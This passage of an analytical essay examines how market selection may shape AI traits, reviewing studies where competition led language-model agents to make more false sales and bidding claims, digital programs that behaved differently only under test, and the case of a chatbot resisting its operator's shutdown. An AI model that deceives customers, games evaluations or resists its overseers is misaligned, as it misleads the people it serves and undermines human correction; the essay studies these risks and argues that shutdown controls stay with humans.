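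The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. Let $t$ be an agent's token use and $z$ its accuracy, and suppose that fitness falls steadily as token use rises, so that $w = a - bt$, with $b$ positive. The selection term for accuracy is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a - bt,\, z)}{\bar w} = -\,\frac{b \operatorname{Cov}(t, z)}{\bar w}$$

Accuracy does not directly affect fitness here, but agents pay for tokens, so selection lowers average accuracy whenever the more accurate agents use more tokens. If accuracy and token use were uncorrelated, charging for tokens would not lower average accuracy.

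Defences against misuse could disappear in the same way. A retailer's chatbot that looks up an order before granting a refund uses more tokens than one that grants it immediately. An operator who always keeps the prompt that uses the fewest tokens might therefore lose the check without deciding to remove it. But pressure to save tokens could favour other defences, such as refusals, because refusing to write a swindler's letter takes fewer tokens than writing it. The effect on a defence depends on how many tokens it adds or saves, which nobody measured in this experiment.

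A market that charges for tokens could still favour accurate agents if it also fined errors heavily enough. Pilgrim and colleagues did not run a market with both the charge and the fine, but their averages allow a rough calculation. The final agents in the error-fining market used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token-charging market, and were wrong 84 percentage points less often. At one unit per token, the extra accuracy would be worth the extra tokens only if a wrong answer cost more than about 337 units on average. With a fine of 500 units, customers would have to catch about two-thirds of all errors.

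In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents spent energy on each token they used, earned it only by answering questions correctly, and shut down when they ran out. Larger models spent more per token. When each agent tried to maximise its own energy, the three smallest lasted all 30 rounds in every run, while the two largest lasted 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average. When the energy charge per token was the same for every model, none shut down. The larger models' survival therefore depended on the charge the researchers set. No agent left successors, so no trait could build up over generations.

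### Competition and deception

A wrong answer is bad service, but not necessarily an attempt to mislead. Other researchers have tested whether competition also leads to deception, but in their experiments the change occurs within a single model or agent, not because some agents survive and others don't.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win an audience's approval with sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular message and, in a second version, on the comments as well. This is like a developer training its next model on what customers liked, but the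 experiment did not include competition between lineages or models going out of business.

After training with comments, both models beat their untrained versions in all three tasks, by between 0.5 and 7.5 percentage points more than an even split. GPT-4o then checked their messages for harmful content:

| Share of messages with harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
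|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small, but the paper's summary makes them sound larger by giving relative changes. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, which is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The two figures also come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent.

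The false claims may not have been what won people over. Qwen misrepresented products about 40 percent more often after training with comments, but its sales hardly improved. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, while Llama's fell. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of short biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

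Real people also preferred sales pitches from the trained Llama model, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). But they only read the pitches. A customer who bought a phone case described as silicone and received a plastic one might choose differently next time.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which agents rewrote their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, and a simulated client chose between them. In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, while the other needs ten days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bidder has to admit that it cannot meet one of the requirements, but a dishonest one can promise to meet both, because the client judges only the bids and never sees whether the shop opens on time.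 After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, considered why, and revised its instructions once.

Without explicit permission to deceive, agents based on six different models won 2 to 10 percent of sessions before the revision and 20 to 48 percent afterwards. They already made false claims in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before the revision, and in 90 to 98 percent afterwards. The share of turns containing false claims rose more, for example from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5. The client had to name one of two bidders as the winner, so the two win rates should add up to 100 percent, but the rates reported before the revision never add up to more than 16 percent. This makes it hard to judge how much the revision helped.

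Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common. A single revision by a single agent cannot establish that. Testing it would require introducing honest agents into a population of deceivers and seeing whether honesty spreads.

Agents advised to win without lying also did well. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, one based on Gemini won every session. Agents given this advice made false claims in fewer of their turns, but some made more false claims in total, so this was not a clean comparison of honesty with deception. When agents used their revised instructions in unfamiliar scenarios, one based on Qwen won 67 percent of the time after advice to be honest and 100 percent after advice to deceive. Agents that had not revised their instructions won 11 to 22 percent of the time,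 so most of the improvement did not depend on advice to deceive.

Deception may also be common without being profitable. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes bargaining between agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, some of which had private information. The informed agents were systematically dishonest and the others were mildly credulous, but the dishonesty did not lead to better deals. The informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more. If agents in such a market survived according to their profits, selection would be unlikely to favour dishonest agents.

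### Agents that know the rules

Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell their agents about the market, so that any change would come from selection or from the rewriting of prompts. In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes told their agents the rules, including that only the most successful half would survive (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024).

Twelve agents each began a game with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds they met in new pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to its partner, who received double the amount. The donor could see what share of its wealth the partner had given in the previous round, and some of what earlier partners had done. After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs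 for each of three models.

Giving makes the donor poorer, but this contest can still favour it if other agents reward generosity. Over the generations, populations based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of their five runs, and their later strategies gave less to agents that had been stingy. Those based on GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five runs, as their agents gave less. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement.

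Small differences at the start may have mattered too. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away at least 50 percent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two runs that failed. Letting agents spend units to destroy twice as many of a partner's had opposite effects on different models. The option seemed to help the Claude populations, which hardly ever used it, while Gemini agents punished their partners in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

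This design has inheritance and unequal survival, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this bias might explain part of the difference between models. They had no version in which agents survived at random, so they could not separate the effect of the bias from that of selection.

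Knowing about a penalty does not always change agents' behaviour. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) compares six ways of telling merchant agents to be honest while they compete for sales. Only a warning that dishonesty would damage their reputation made a substantial difference. With that warning, the fabrication rate under pressure to win fell to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was still 81 percent for Gemma and 72 percent for Llama. Selection could still make honest merchants more common, even among models that ignore warnings, if dishonest merchants lost sales and went bankrupt.

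### From simulated markets to real ones

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows that selection can degrade a trait when copying and bankruptcy are certain, but not how often real markets work this way. The experimenters replaced every bankrupt agent with an altered copy of a profitable one, without checking why that agent was profitable. A real company would probably investigate if its chatbot's accuracy fell to 10 percent.

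Correcting the faults of failed agents can matter more than copying successful ones. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) used a similar market to improve groups of specialised agents. The agents bid for the right to work on a problem, earned money when their work led to success, and went bankrupt if they did not earn enough. The system made altered copies of rich agents and replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose new prompt was written to correct its predecessor's faults. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.9 percent to an average of 43.9 percent across runs, and to 57.0 percent in the best run. On financial research tasks, the full system averaged 52.5 percent, compared with 33.5 percent without the copies of rich agents and 26.0 percent without the corrected replacements. Engineers who repair a failing product are doing something closer to these corrections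 than to the blind copying in Pilgrim's market.

All of Pilgrim's agents also ran on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and did one kind of task, for which the experimenters had adjusted some settings in a pilot. The link between accuracy and token use might be much weaker for a model that can use a calculator. Vallinder and Hughes found that the same rules could have opposite effects on different models, so other models may not respond as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Pilgrim's agents could change only through their prompts, whereas commercial developers also retrain the weights. Retraining could restore a skill that a bad prompt had suppressed, or remove a skill so that no prompt could bring it back.

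The most important omission seems to be customers who check the work. In the token-charging market, agents still earned 100 units per answer when nine in ten answers were wrong. Real customers would complain or leave, at least where the errors were easy to see.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes something similar in a real product. In April 2026 the company added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and the company removed the instruction after four days. In March it had also reduced the assistant's default amount of reasoning to make it respond faster. Most users kept the new setting, but complaints about the assistant's work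 led the company to reverse the change about a month later. In both cases, the company corrected the fault by changing its own product before a better-designed competitor displaced it.

Economists call a service such as car repair a credence good because customers find it hard to know whether they needed it, even after paying. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated markets for such services, with language models as both experts and customers. Competition did not appear to discipline the experts. In one version, customers avoided every expert, including one whose prices gave it no reason to cheat. Honest sellers gain no advantage if customers cannot recognise them, so a market like this cannot select for honesty.

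Information about a seller's past may help more than some formal rules. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) finds little benefit from a rule that stops expert sellers from overcharging. When customers could consider an expert's reputation, total income under that rule was higher, and dishonesty appeared slightly lower.

Defences against misuse can be as hard to judge as car repairs. A retailer can count the fraudulent refunds it discovers, but it cannot tell from ordinary use whether its chatbot would resist a trick nobody has tried yet.

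## When exploitation leads to defences

A retailer can count the money it loses when people trick its chatbot, even though it may not know how the chatbot would handle a new trick. If those losses lead it to keep a chatbot that resists the tricks, and later chatbots inherit the resistance, exploitation has led to a defence through selection.

Exploitation leads to defences only if AI systems differ in how well they resist misuse, their successors inherit the difference, and the defence costs less than the loss it prevents. The loss must fall on whoever decides the system's future resources, usually the operator, who decides how many instances to run, or the developer, who decides what to build on. Harm to anyone else affects selection only if it also causes a loss for that decision-maker, for example through a lawsuit, a fine or customers leaving.

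For an operator, the last condition can be written as

$$e\,(L + \varphi H) > d$$

Here $L$ is what misuse costs the operator, $H$ is the harm to everyone else, and $\varphi$ is the share of that harm that comes back to the operator. The defence stops a share $e$ of the misuse and costs $d$, including any lost sales.

A defence can disappear when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, as can happen in crops. *Effects of a Wild Wheat Genotype on Aphid-Parasitoid Interactions* cites an analysis of many studies in which domestication consistently reduced plants' resistance to the animals that eat them, although it had no consistent effect on particular defensive traits. Breeding for yield and flavour often weakens a plant's defences, and traits that a plant needs in the wild may be useless on a farm. Similarly, if operators filter every message before it reaches the model, the model's own refusals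 may add little protection while annoying customers, and developers may stop maintaining them. Anyone who later ran the weights without the filter would have a poorly defended model.

### Who loses from misuse

Since only some losses count, the effect of selection depends on who bears them.

| Who loses | Example | What selection tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | A shopper tricks a chatbot into granting a refund | Defences that cost less than the losses |
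| Paying users | Hidden instructions make an assistant forward a user's private emails | Defences, if users notice the harm and can leave |
| Third parties, when a customer misuses the system | A swindler has an assistant write fraudulent letters | Permissiveness, unless the harm comes back to the operator |
| Third parties, when the operator misuses the system | A company uses its own chatbot to run a fake charity | Obedience |

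The prediction that selection favours defences is clearest when misuse costs the operator money, because the operator also chooses which system to run. Even then, some misuse will remain. A retailer that loses $1,000 a month to refund fraud has no financial reason to spend $1,500 a month preventing it.

The company that loses the money may also depend on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Only the firms pay when the model does something harmful, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on it than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with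 fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider benefits only through higher fees, which it has to bargain for, so it gets only part of what its safety training is worth to the firms and may invest too little. But its training helps every firm at once, so with enough firms it may invest so much that they add nothing of their own. The analysis covers common, lower-impact failures that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic ones.

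Users who suffer harm have a reason to switch to a better-defended assistant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the related point that people take some care to avoid accidents that would hurt them, even when an insurer would cover the financial loss. But users can respond only to harm they notice and trace to the assistant. Someone whose private emails leak may find out months later, when a criminal opens a bank account in their name, and may never suspect the assistant. Selection should therefore produce better defences against obvious harms to users than against hidden ones.

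An operator may gain when a paying customer misuses its system to harm somebody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of fake intimate images, whose victims suffer the psychological and social harm. A service that refuses to make such images loses the customers who want them. It may also lose honest customers, who are probably far more numerous, if it sometimes refuses harmless requests. Selection could then favour permissive systems even if criminals contributed almost nothing to revenue.

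Misuse by the operator is the hardest to select against, since the person giving the harmful orders also chooses the model. A company that runs fake charities will replace a chatbot that refuses to lie to donors. Cowen's military buyers likewise want models that follow orders. Honest operators add to the pressure against refusals, because they have little reason to pay for refusals that would restrict only themselves. They do have a reason to pay for some protection against their own staff. A bank would want its model to refuse when an employee tries to move the bank's money to a private account, because the bank would bear the loss.

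### Passing harm back to the operator

Suppose that misuse of a system costs its operator 2 units of money per period and outsiders 50, and that a fully effective defence costs 3. The defence would prevent harm worth 52, but the operator would spend 3 to save only 2. If the law makes the operator compensate outsiders for half their losses, misuse costs the operator 2 + 25 = 27, so the defence saves the operator 24 more than it costs.

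If operators spend whatever they have left on compute, liability also makes selection much faster. Suppose each system earns 100 per period. Without liability, an undefended system leaves its operator with 98 and a defended one with 97, so the undefended lineage grows about 1 percent faster per period and takes about 68 periods to double in size relative to the defended one. With liability, the amounts are 73 and 97, and the defended lineage doubles relative to the undefended one in about two and a half periods.

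In this example, the defence is worth its cost if the operator bears more than 2 percent of the outside harm. Even a law that requires full compensation would not meet this condition if victims could identify the responsible system in only one case in a hundred. The threshold rises if the people misusing the system are paying for it. If they pay 10 per period and the defence drives them all away, its full cost rises to 13 and the threshold to 22 percent. A weak defence that costs 3 but stops only a tenth of the misuse is not worth its cost even if the operator bears half the outside harm, because it saves the operator only 2.7.

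The operator's payments must also depend on whether it has the defence. If its liability insurance premium is the same either way, the insurer bears the loss and the operator again has no reason to spend the 3. Insurance preserves the incentive if the insurer charges well-defended operators sufficiently less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that insurers can encourage care towards others only as far as the law makes companies liable.

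Several companies may be able to prevent the same misuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the legal economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties could reduce it, any party exempt from liability will tend to invest too little in doing so. Suppose a scammer uses a shop's chatbot to send messages. The shop could limit how many messages the chatbot sends, and the developer could train the model to recognise fraud. If only the shop is liable, the developer has a reason to act only if shops will pay more for the safer model or choose it over others.

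Larger penalties reduce accidents, but with diminishing returns. In Tsoy's model, the probability of an accident falls as a power of the amount of safety training data. If doubling the data halves accidents, then doubling the cost of each accident leads firms that do their own training to use about 41 percent more data in total, which reduces accidents by about 29 percent. The penalties also reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI.

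### Parasites among self-copying programs

Experiments with programs that copy themselves show selection for defences more directly than any evidence from AI markets. The best-known early system is Tierra, a virtual computer that Ray (1991) describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Its programs share a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and take turns using the processor. Ray started with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and random mutations produced variants. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, the system began deleting programs, mostly older ones and those that made many errors.

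Programs in Tierra cannot write over each other's code, but they can run it. One mutation altered a marker in the middle of a program, which then read the marker as its end and copied only its first 45 instructions. The shortened offspring lacked the instructions for copying, but could reproduce by running those of a nearby program. Such parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space and needed less computation to copy themselves because they were shorter.

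Some hosts with 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced for a while and then its line died out, whereas parasites placed with the original 80-instruction program survived indefinitely. In longer runs, 79-instruction hosts sometimes dominated for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread.

The resistance did not always last. Ray tested 15 variants of a 51-instruction parasite against one resistant host, and the fifteenth survived alongside it. Ray (1996) reports in *immunity* that parasites often overcame a defence and hosts then evolved another. Some hosts exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran such a host's copying code, the code took over the parasite's processor time and used it to copy the host, which eventually drove the parasites extinct.

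It is hard to tell from these runs how much the parasites contributed to the spread of resistant hosts, which may have had other advantages. The resistant hosts were one instruction shorter, but that alone probably doesn't explain their spread, since hosts of 79 and 80 instructions were evenly matched when Ray had them compete.

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in Avida, a later system of the same kind. Hosts obtained resources by performing at least one of nine logical functions. A parasite could infect only a host that shared one of its functions, and then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. A host could therefore become resistant by switching to a function the parasites could not perform.

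The most complex function evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them, even though hosts received no extra resources for harder functions. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up with simpler functions than those that still faced parasites. Hosts that faced a fixed mix of parasites, copied from the halfway point of the earlier runs, also evolved less complexity than hosts whose parasites kept evolving. This suggests that a chatbot selected for resisting a fixed list of tricks may end up with weaker defences than one whose attackers keep adapting.

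Resistance has disadvantages in these systems too. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that performing more functions, or more complex ones, makes a program longer and slower to copy. Biologists use such disadvantages to explain why genes for defence do not always spread quickly to a whole population.

### Theft that destroys energy

In Avida, a parasite can use all the processor time it takes, but Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of theft that destroys part of what it takes in *Tapes Together Strong*. They began with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and shared a memory with a randomly chosen partner. Running an instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy was more likely to run the next one. There was no command for copying, so a program could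 reproduce only if its instructions wrote its own code over its partner's.

Another instruction, STEAL, took energy from the partner. The stealing program kept 80 percent of it, and the rest was lost. Over six million rounds, self-copying programs emerged from the random code, and stealing stayed at low levels regardless of how much energy each theft took. This happened even though programs were paired at random and could not remember earlier encounters.

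The paper's explanation is that thieves can use up the energy they need for copying. A program can copy itself in as few as 11 steps, and a pair begins with at least 48 units of energy. If a thief takes $\delta$ units at each step, the pair loses $1 + 0.2\delta$ units per step: one to run the instruction and the rest through waste. The energy runs out before the thief has finished copying itself if

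$$48 < 11\,(1 + 0.2\,\delta)$$

which is true when $\delta$ is more than about 17. This calculation uses average energy and ignores anything saved from earlier rounds. In a test without mutations, which began with a small number of working copiers and some STEAL instructions, stealing did fall sharply when the amount taken each time rose from 16 to 32 units.

But starvation cannot be the whole explanation. In another set of runs, Jha and colleagues made STEAL easier to evolve and varied both the amount taken and the share the thief kept. Thieves averaged 21 percent of the population when they kept a quarter of what they took and 20 percent when they kept 95 percent, so wasting less did not help them much. They were more common when they took 64 units at a time (30 percent) than when they took 4 (11 percent). Thieves stayed a minority on average, but heavier theft did not reliably make them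 rarer.

Whether exploitation spreads can also depend on timing. In a simpler model with 1,000 agents, Jha and colleagues varied only whether the choice of which agent in a pair to copy depended on their energy before or after the theft. When it depended on energy after the theft, thieves took over the population, even though theft between thieves reduced their total energy. When it depended on energy before the theft, honest agents took over, because the stolen energy arrived too late to affect that round. Honest agents also took over in this environment when agents could inherit different timing rules. Similarly, a company that profits from fraud might use the money to expand long before any fine arrives.

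Stealing also spread widely in one variant of the original experiment, where the program with more energy always ran first and programs could share energy as well as steal it. Whether theft is suppressed therefore depends on exactly how energy affects copying.

Jha and colleagues call a program "cooperative" if it does not steal while copying itself, but all successful programs in this experiment reproduce by overwriting their partners, so cooperative programs also do harm. In one recorded encounter, a thief drained its partner until the thief had more energy. The partner still defended itself by attacking the thief. It overwrote the STEAL instruction, diverted the thief to a command that stopped it, and began copying itself over the thief's code.

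### Useful traits and copying

A trait that helps a program succeed can still be lost if the program is bad at copying itself. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, divided 524,288 random programs into 32 groups and gave each group its own mathematical formula to calculate. A program that gave the right answers was certain to interact with another when its turn came, while one that failed had a 30 percent chance. Even a successful program still had to copy itself by writing itself over its partner.

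The first programs to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, so they displaced programs that could solve problems, and the number of solved problems fell. Later, copiers that needed only a few bytes took over, which left room for calculation, and problem-solving recovered. Compact copiers also took over when there were no problems to solve, because mutations were less likely to break them, but the change happened much faster when there were problems.

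Commercial defences face a comparable difficulty, since a well-defended chatbot can keep its customers for years without any developer building on it.

Difficult traits may also depend on simpler ones. Programs in completely separate groups learned only the simplest formulas. When 5 percent of interactions paired programs from across the whole population, solutions to easier problems became starting points for harder ones. A defence against a rare and elaborate attack might similarly be easier to develop if its components were already useful against simpler attacks. In the Avida experiment, the parasites seem to have applied this sort of gradual pressure by repeatedly forcing hosts to find new functions.

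Cicala and colleagues also penalised programs for answering slowly during tests. Programs began stopping as soon as they had the answer, and in a minority of runs they stopped early only when they were being tested. They could do this because one stored value was usually above zero in tests and always zero otherwise. These 32-byte programs had no intention to mislead anyone, but the result shows that selection can make behaviour in tests differ from behaviour elsewhere whenever the two settings differ detectably.

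### How digital theft differs from AI misuse

In Avida and in Jha's experiment, theft takes the processor time or energy that programs use to copy themselves, so it immediately reduces the victim's reproduction. This happens without anyone having to notice the loss, trace its cause or decide to act on it. Even in Tierra, where parasites take nothing directly from their hosts, the two compete for the memory they need to reproduce.

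Most misuse of AI does not reduce the computing power a system runs on. A swindler who uses an assistant to write letters pays for the computing power and may help fund more instances. Refund fraud through a retailer's chatbot takes money from the retailer, but the retailer may keep running the same chatbot on the same number of chips. The loss affects the chatbot's future only if someone traces it to the chatbot and responds by changing or replacing the system.

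The closest commercial equivalent is probably getting a retailer's chatbot to write software for free. If this takes up 10 percent of the chatbot's compute, the retailer must either serve shoppers with what is left or buy about 11 percent more. A chatbot that stuck to questions about the shop would be cheaper to run, so the retailer has a direct reason to prefer it. But the retailer could also just limit the length of the answers, without changing the model.

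These experiments therefore support the prediction that exploitation can produce defences when the victim's own resources are at stake. They provide no evidence that selection protects third parties, because the simulated worlds contain nobody like the grandparent who never used the system but loses money to a swindler.

### Defences against attackers and against overseers

A trait that protects an AI system from attackers can also prevent the people responsible for it from changing it. In Jha's experiment, a program that nobody could overwrite would last longer no matter who tried. Similarly, an assistant that ignored every attempt to change its instructions would be safe from hijackers, but its developer could not correct it.

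Authorised people should still be able to inspect, correct and stop a system that resists misuse. A chatbot that refuses a refund to a stranger who claims to be the manager protects the retailer. If it also ignores the real manager's order to shut down, it protects only its own operation. The chatbot could tell these cases apart by checking the person's identity, but not by resisting instructions in general.

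As long as people choose which AI systems to keep in use, a system that openly resists them should usually be at a disadvantage, though hidden resistance could still spread. If people did not control selection, a system that resisted removal would have an advantage even if it protected nobody else.

The distinction is hardest to draw when the operator is the one misusing the system. A model that refuses to write letters for its operator's fake charity protects the public by disobeying the person in charge of it, but it can still let the operator switch it off. This protection is limited, since the operator may then install a more obedient model. To provide stronger protection, the model would have to resist its operator, and a model that did so on a mistaken judgement would be dangerous too. It seems better for the stronger protection to come from developers, courts and others who can restrain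 the operator.

Operators can also place controls on the system outside anything that selection acts on. Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer partly because self-copying programs on a real one might have evolved into viruses that were hard to remove. The programs could exploit one another, but on the real machine they were only data. An operator can likewise put the off switch and the spending limit in software that the model cannot edit. These controls would still work if selection made the model harder to manipulate.

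## How revenue, compute and retirement are linked in commercial AI

The money a commercial AI model earns or loses affects how much it runs only through company decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough about their finances, data centres and retired models to show roughly how revenue affects those decisions, although neither reports how much compute each model receives.

### Revenue and compute at two developers

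Friar gives OpenAI's compute in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, alongside its annualised revenue. Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October 2026, when it published a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Anthropic reports its spending on compute but not how many gigawatts it uses. The Anthropic figures below come from Parekh's newsletter post about the prospectus, *AI* (2026), and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from ratios and growth rates that Parekh gives.

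| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | $2 billion, annualised | 0.2 gigawatts |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion, annualised | 0.6 gigawatts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion, annualised | About 1.9 gigawatts |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion spent |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.4 billion spent |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion spent |

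OpenAI's revenue stayed close to $10 billion per gigawatt. Friar takes this to mean that compute limits revenue, and believes more compute would have brought in more customers sooner. But the three annual figures would look the same if demand had tripled each year and OpenAI had bought compute to match.

Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 31-fold, while its spending on compute grew sixfold. It spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue at the start of that period and 48 cents at the end. Early on, revenue covered less than half of Anthropic's compute spending, and investors made up the difference.

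Compute is also an imperfect measure of how much a model runs. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves its models to customers, which cut serving costs by 20 percent. The same budget could then serve about 25 percent more requests. If we count copies by compute, as Lo and Zhao do, we miss that increase.

### Whether revenue or compute comes first

Companies often commit to compute long before they have the revenue to pay for it. Fortune (2025) reported in November that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to build 30 gigawatts of capacity, more than 100 times its annual revenue of about $13 billion.

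OpenAI has since grown a great deal, but not smoothly. Its revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth then stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the annualised figure had not changed in two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's own projections. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's losses were also growing. Yet in the same month OpenAI arranged to use another 457 megawatts of capacity for six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). That is about a quarter of all the compute it had in 2025. Unlike bacteria, which can grow only on food they have already found,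 a company can expand its compute on the strength of revenue it has not yet earned.

Revenue still matters, because it affects how much compute a company is willing to order and how much investors will lend to it or invest in it. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion. It also said it had ordered several gigawatts of computing capacity from Google and Broadcom, to keep pace with its growth, according to its finance chief. Sales in early 2026 therefore led to an order for compute that should start to arrive in 2027, and later customers will have to pay for it.

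So compute both follows revenue and precedes it. The two companies differ in emphasis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late 2025 that it was better to have the largest revenue than the largest data centre (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic has since made commitments of its own, which press estimates put at between $542 billion and about $800 billion, depending on what they include. Even the lowest estimate is more than eleven years of revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. Tully reports that 70 percent of one $630 billion set of contracts cannot be cancelled. According to Kahn, Anthropic's customers had committed only about $10.8 billion to it as of June 2026.

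If customers abandoned Anthropic's models next year, the company would still have to pay for most of this compute, and would probably use it for something. OpenAI has somewhat more room to adjust, if Friar is right that it commits money in stages as demand appears. Losing customers would reduce either developer's compute slowly, perhaps over years.

Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first. A model that customers prefer could therefore lose compute because its developer's supplier wants the chips for a rival.

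### How developers retire models

An organism dies if it cannot get enough resources, but AI developers mostly retire models that still work and still have users. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to make room for new releases. Many model names contain a date close to the model's release, so we can use the document's retirement schedule to estimate how long those models stayed in service. The seven retired models in its main table lasted between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 13. OpenAI publishes a similar schedule for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

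| Model | Date in its name | End of service through the API | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 21 months |
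| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |

These lifetimes are much shorter than many compute contracts. Forlini reports contracts of up to 20 years, and even a five-year lease would outlast four successive Claude models with the median lifetime. Most of the compute that Anthropic's present models help to pay for will therefore run models that do not exist yet. The present models' success can benefit later models in the lineage, but it does little to keep the present ones running.

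A developer's retirement schedule is also a poor guide to which traits customers prefer. Anthropic promises to keep each of its newest models available for at least a year after release, whether or not it sells well. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, lasted the longest of the seven. This might mean that low running costs help a model stay available longer, but one model is not much evidence.

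When a developer retires a model, it usually moves the model's customers to a successor. Anthropic recommends a replacement for each model, and requests to the old one fail after the retirement date. In ChatGPT the transfer is automatic. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that customised chatbots built on a retired model move to the closest newer one, so their instructions are then used with a model they weren't written for. A successor therefore starts with many customers who didn't choose it, and its early popularity is weak evidence that they prefer its traits.

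The same model can also have different lifetimes in different products, so how long it lasts doesn't depend only on its quality. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, but plans to keep it in the API until April 2027.

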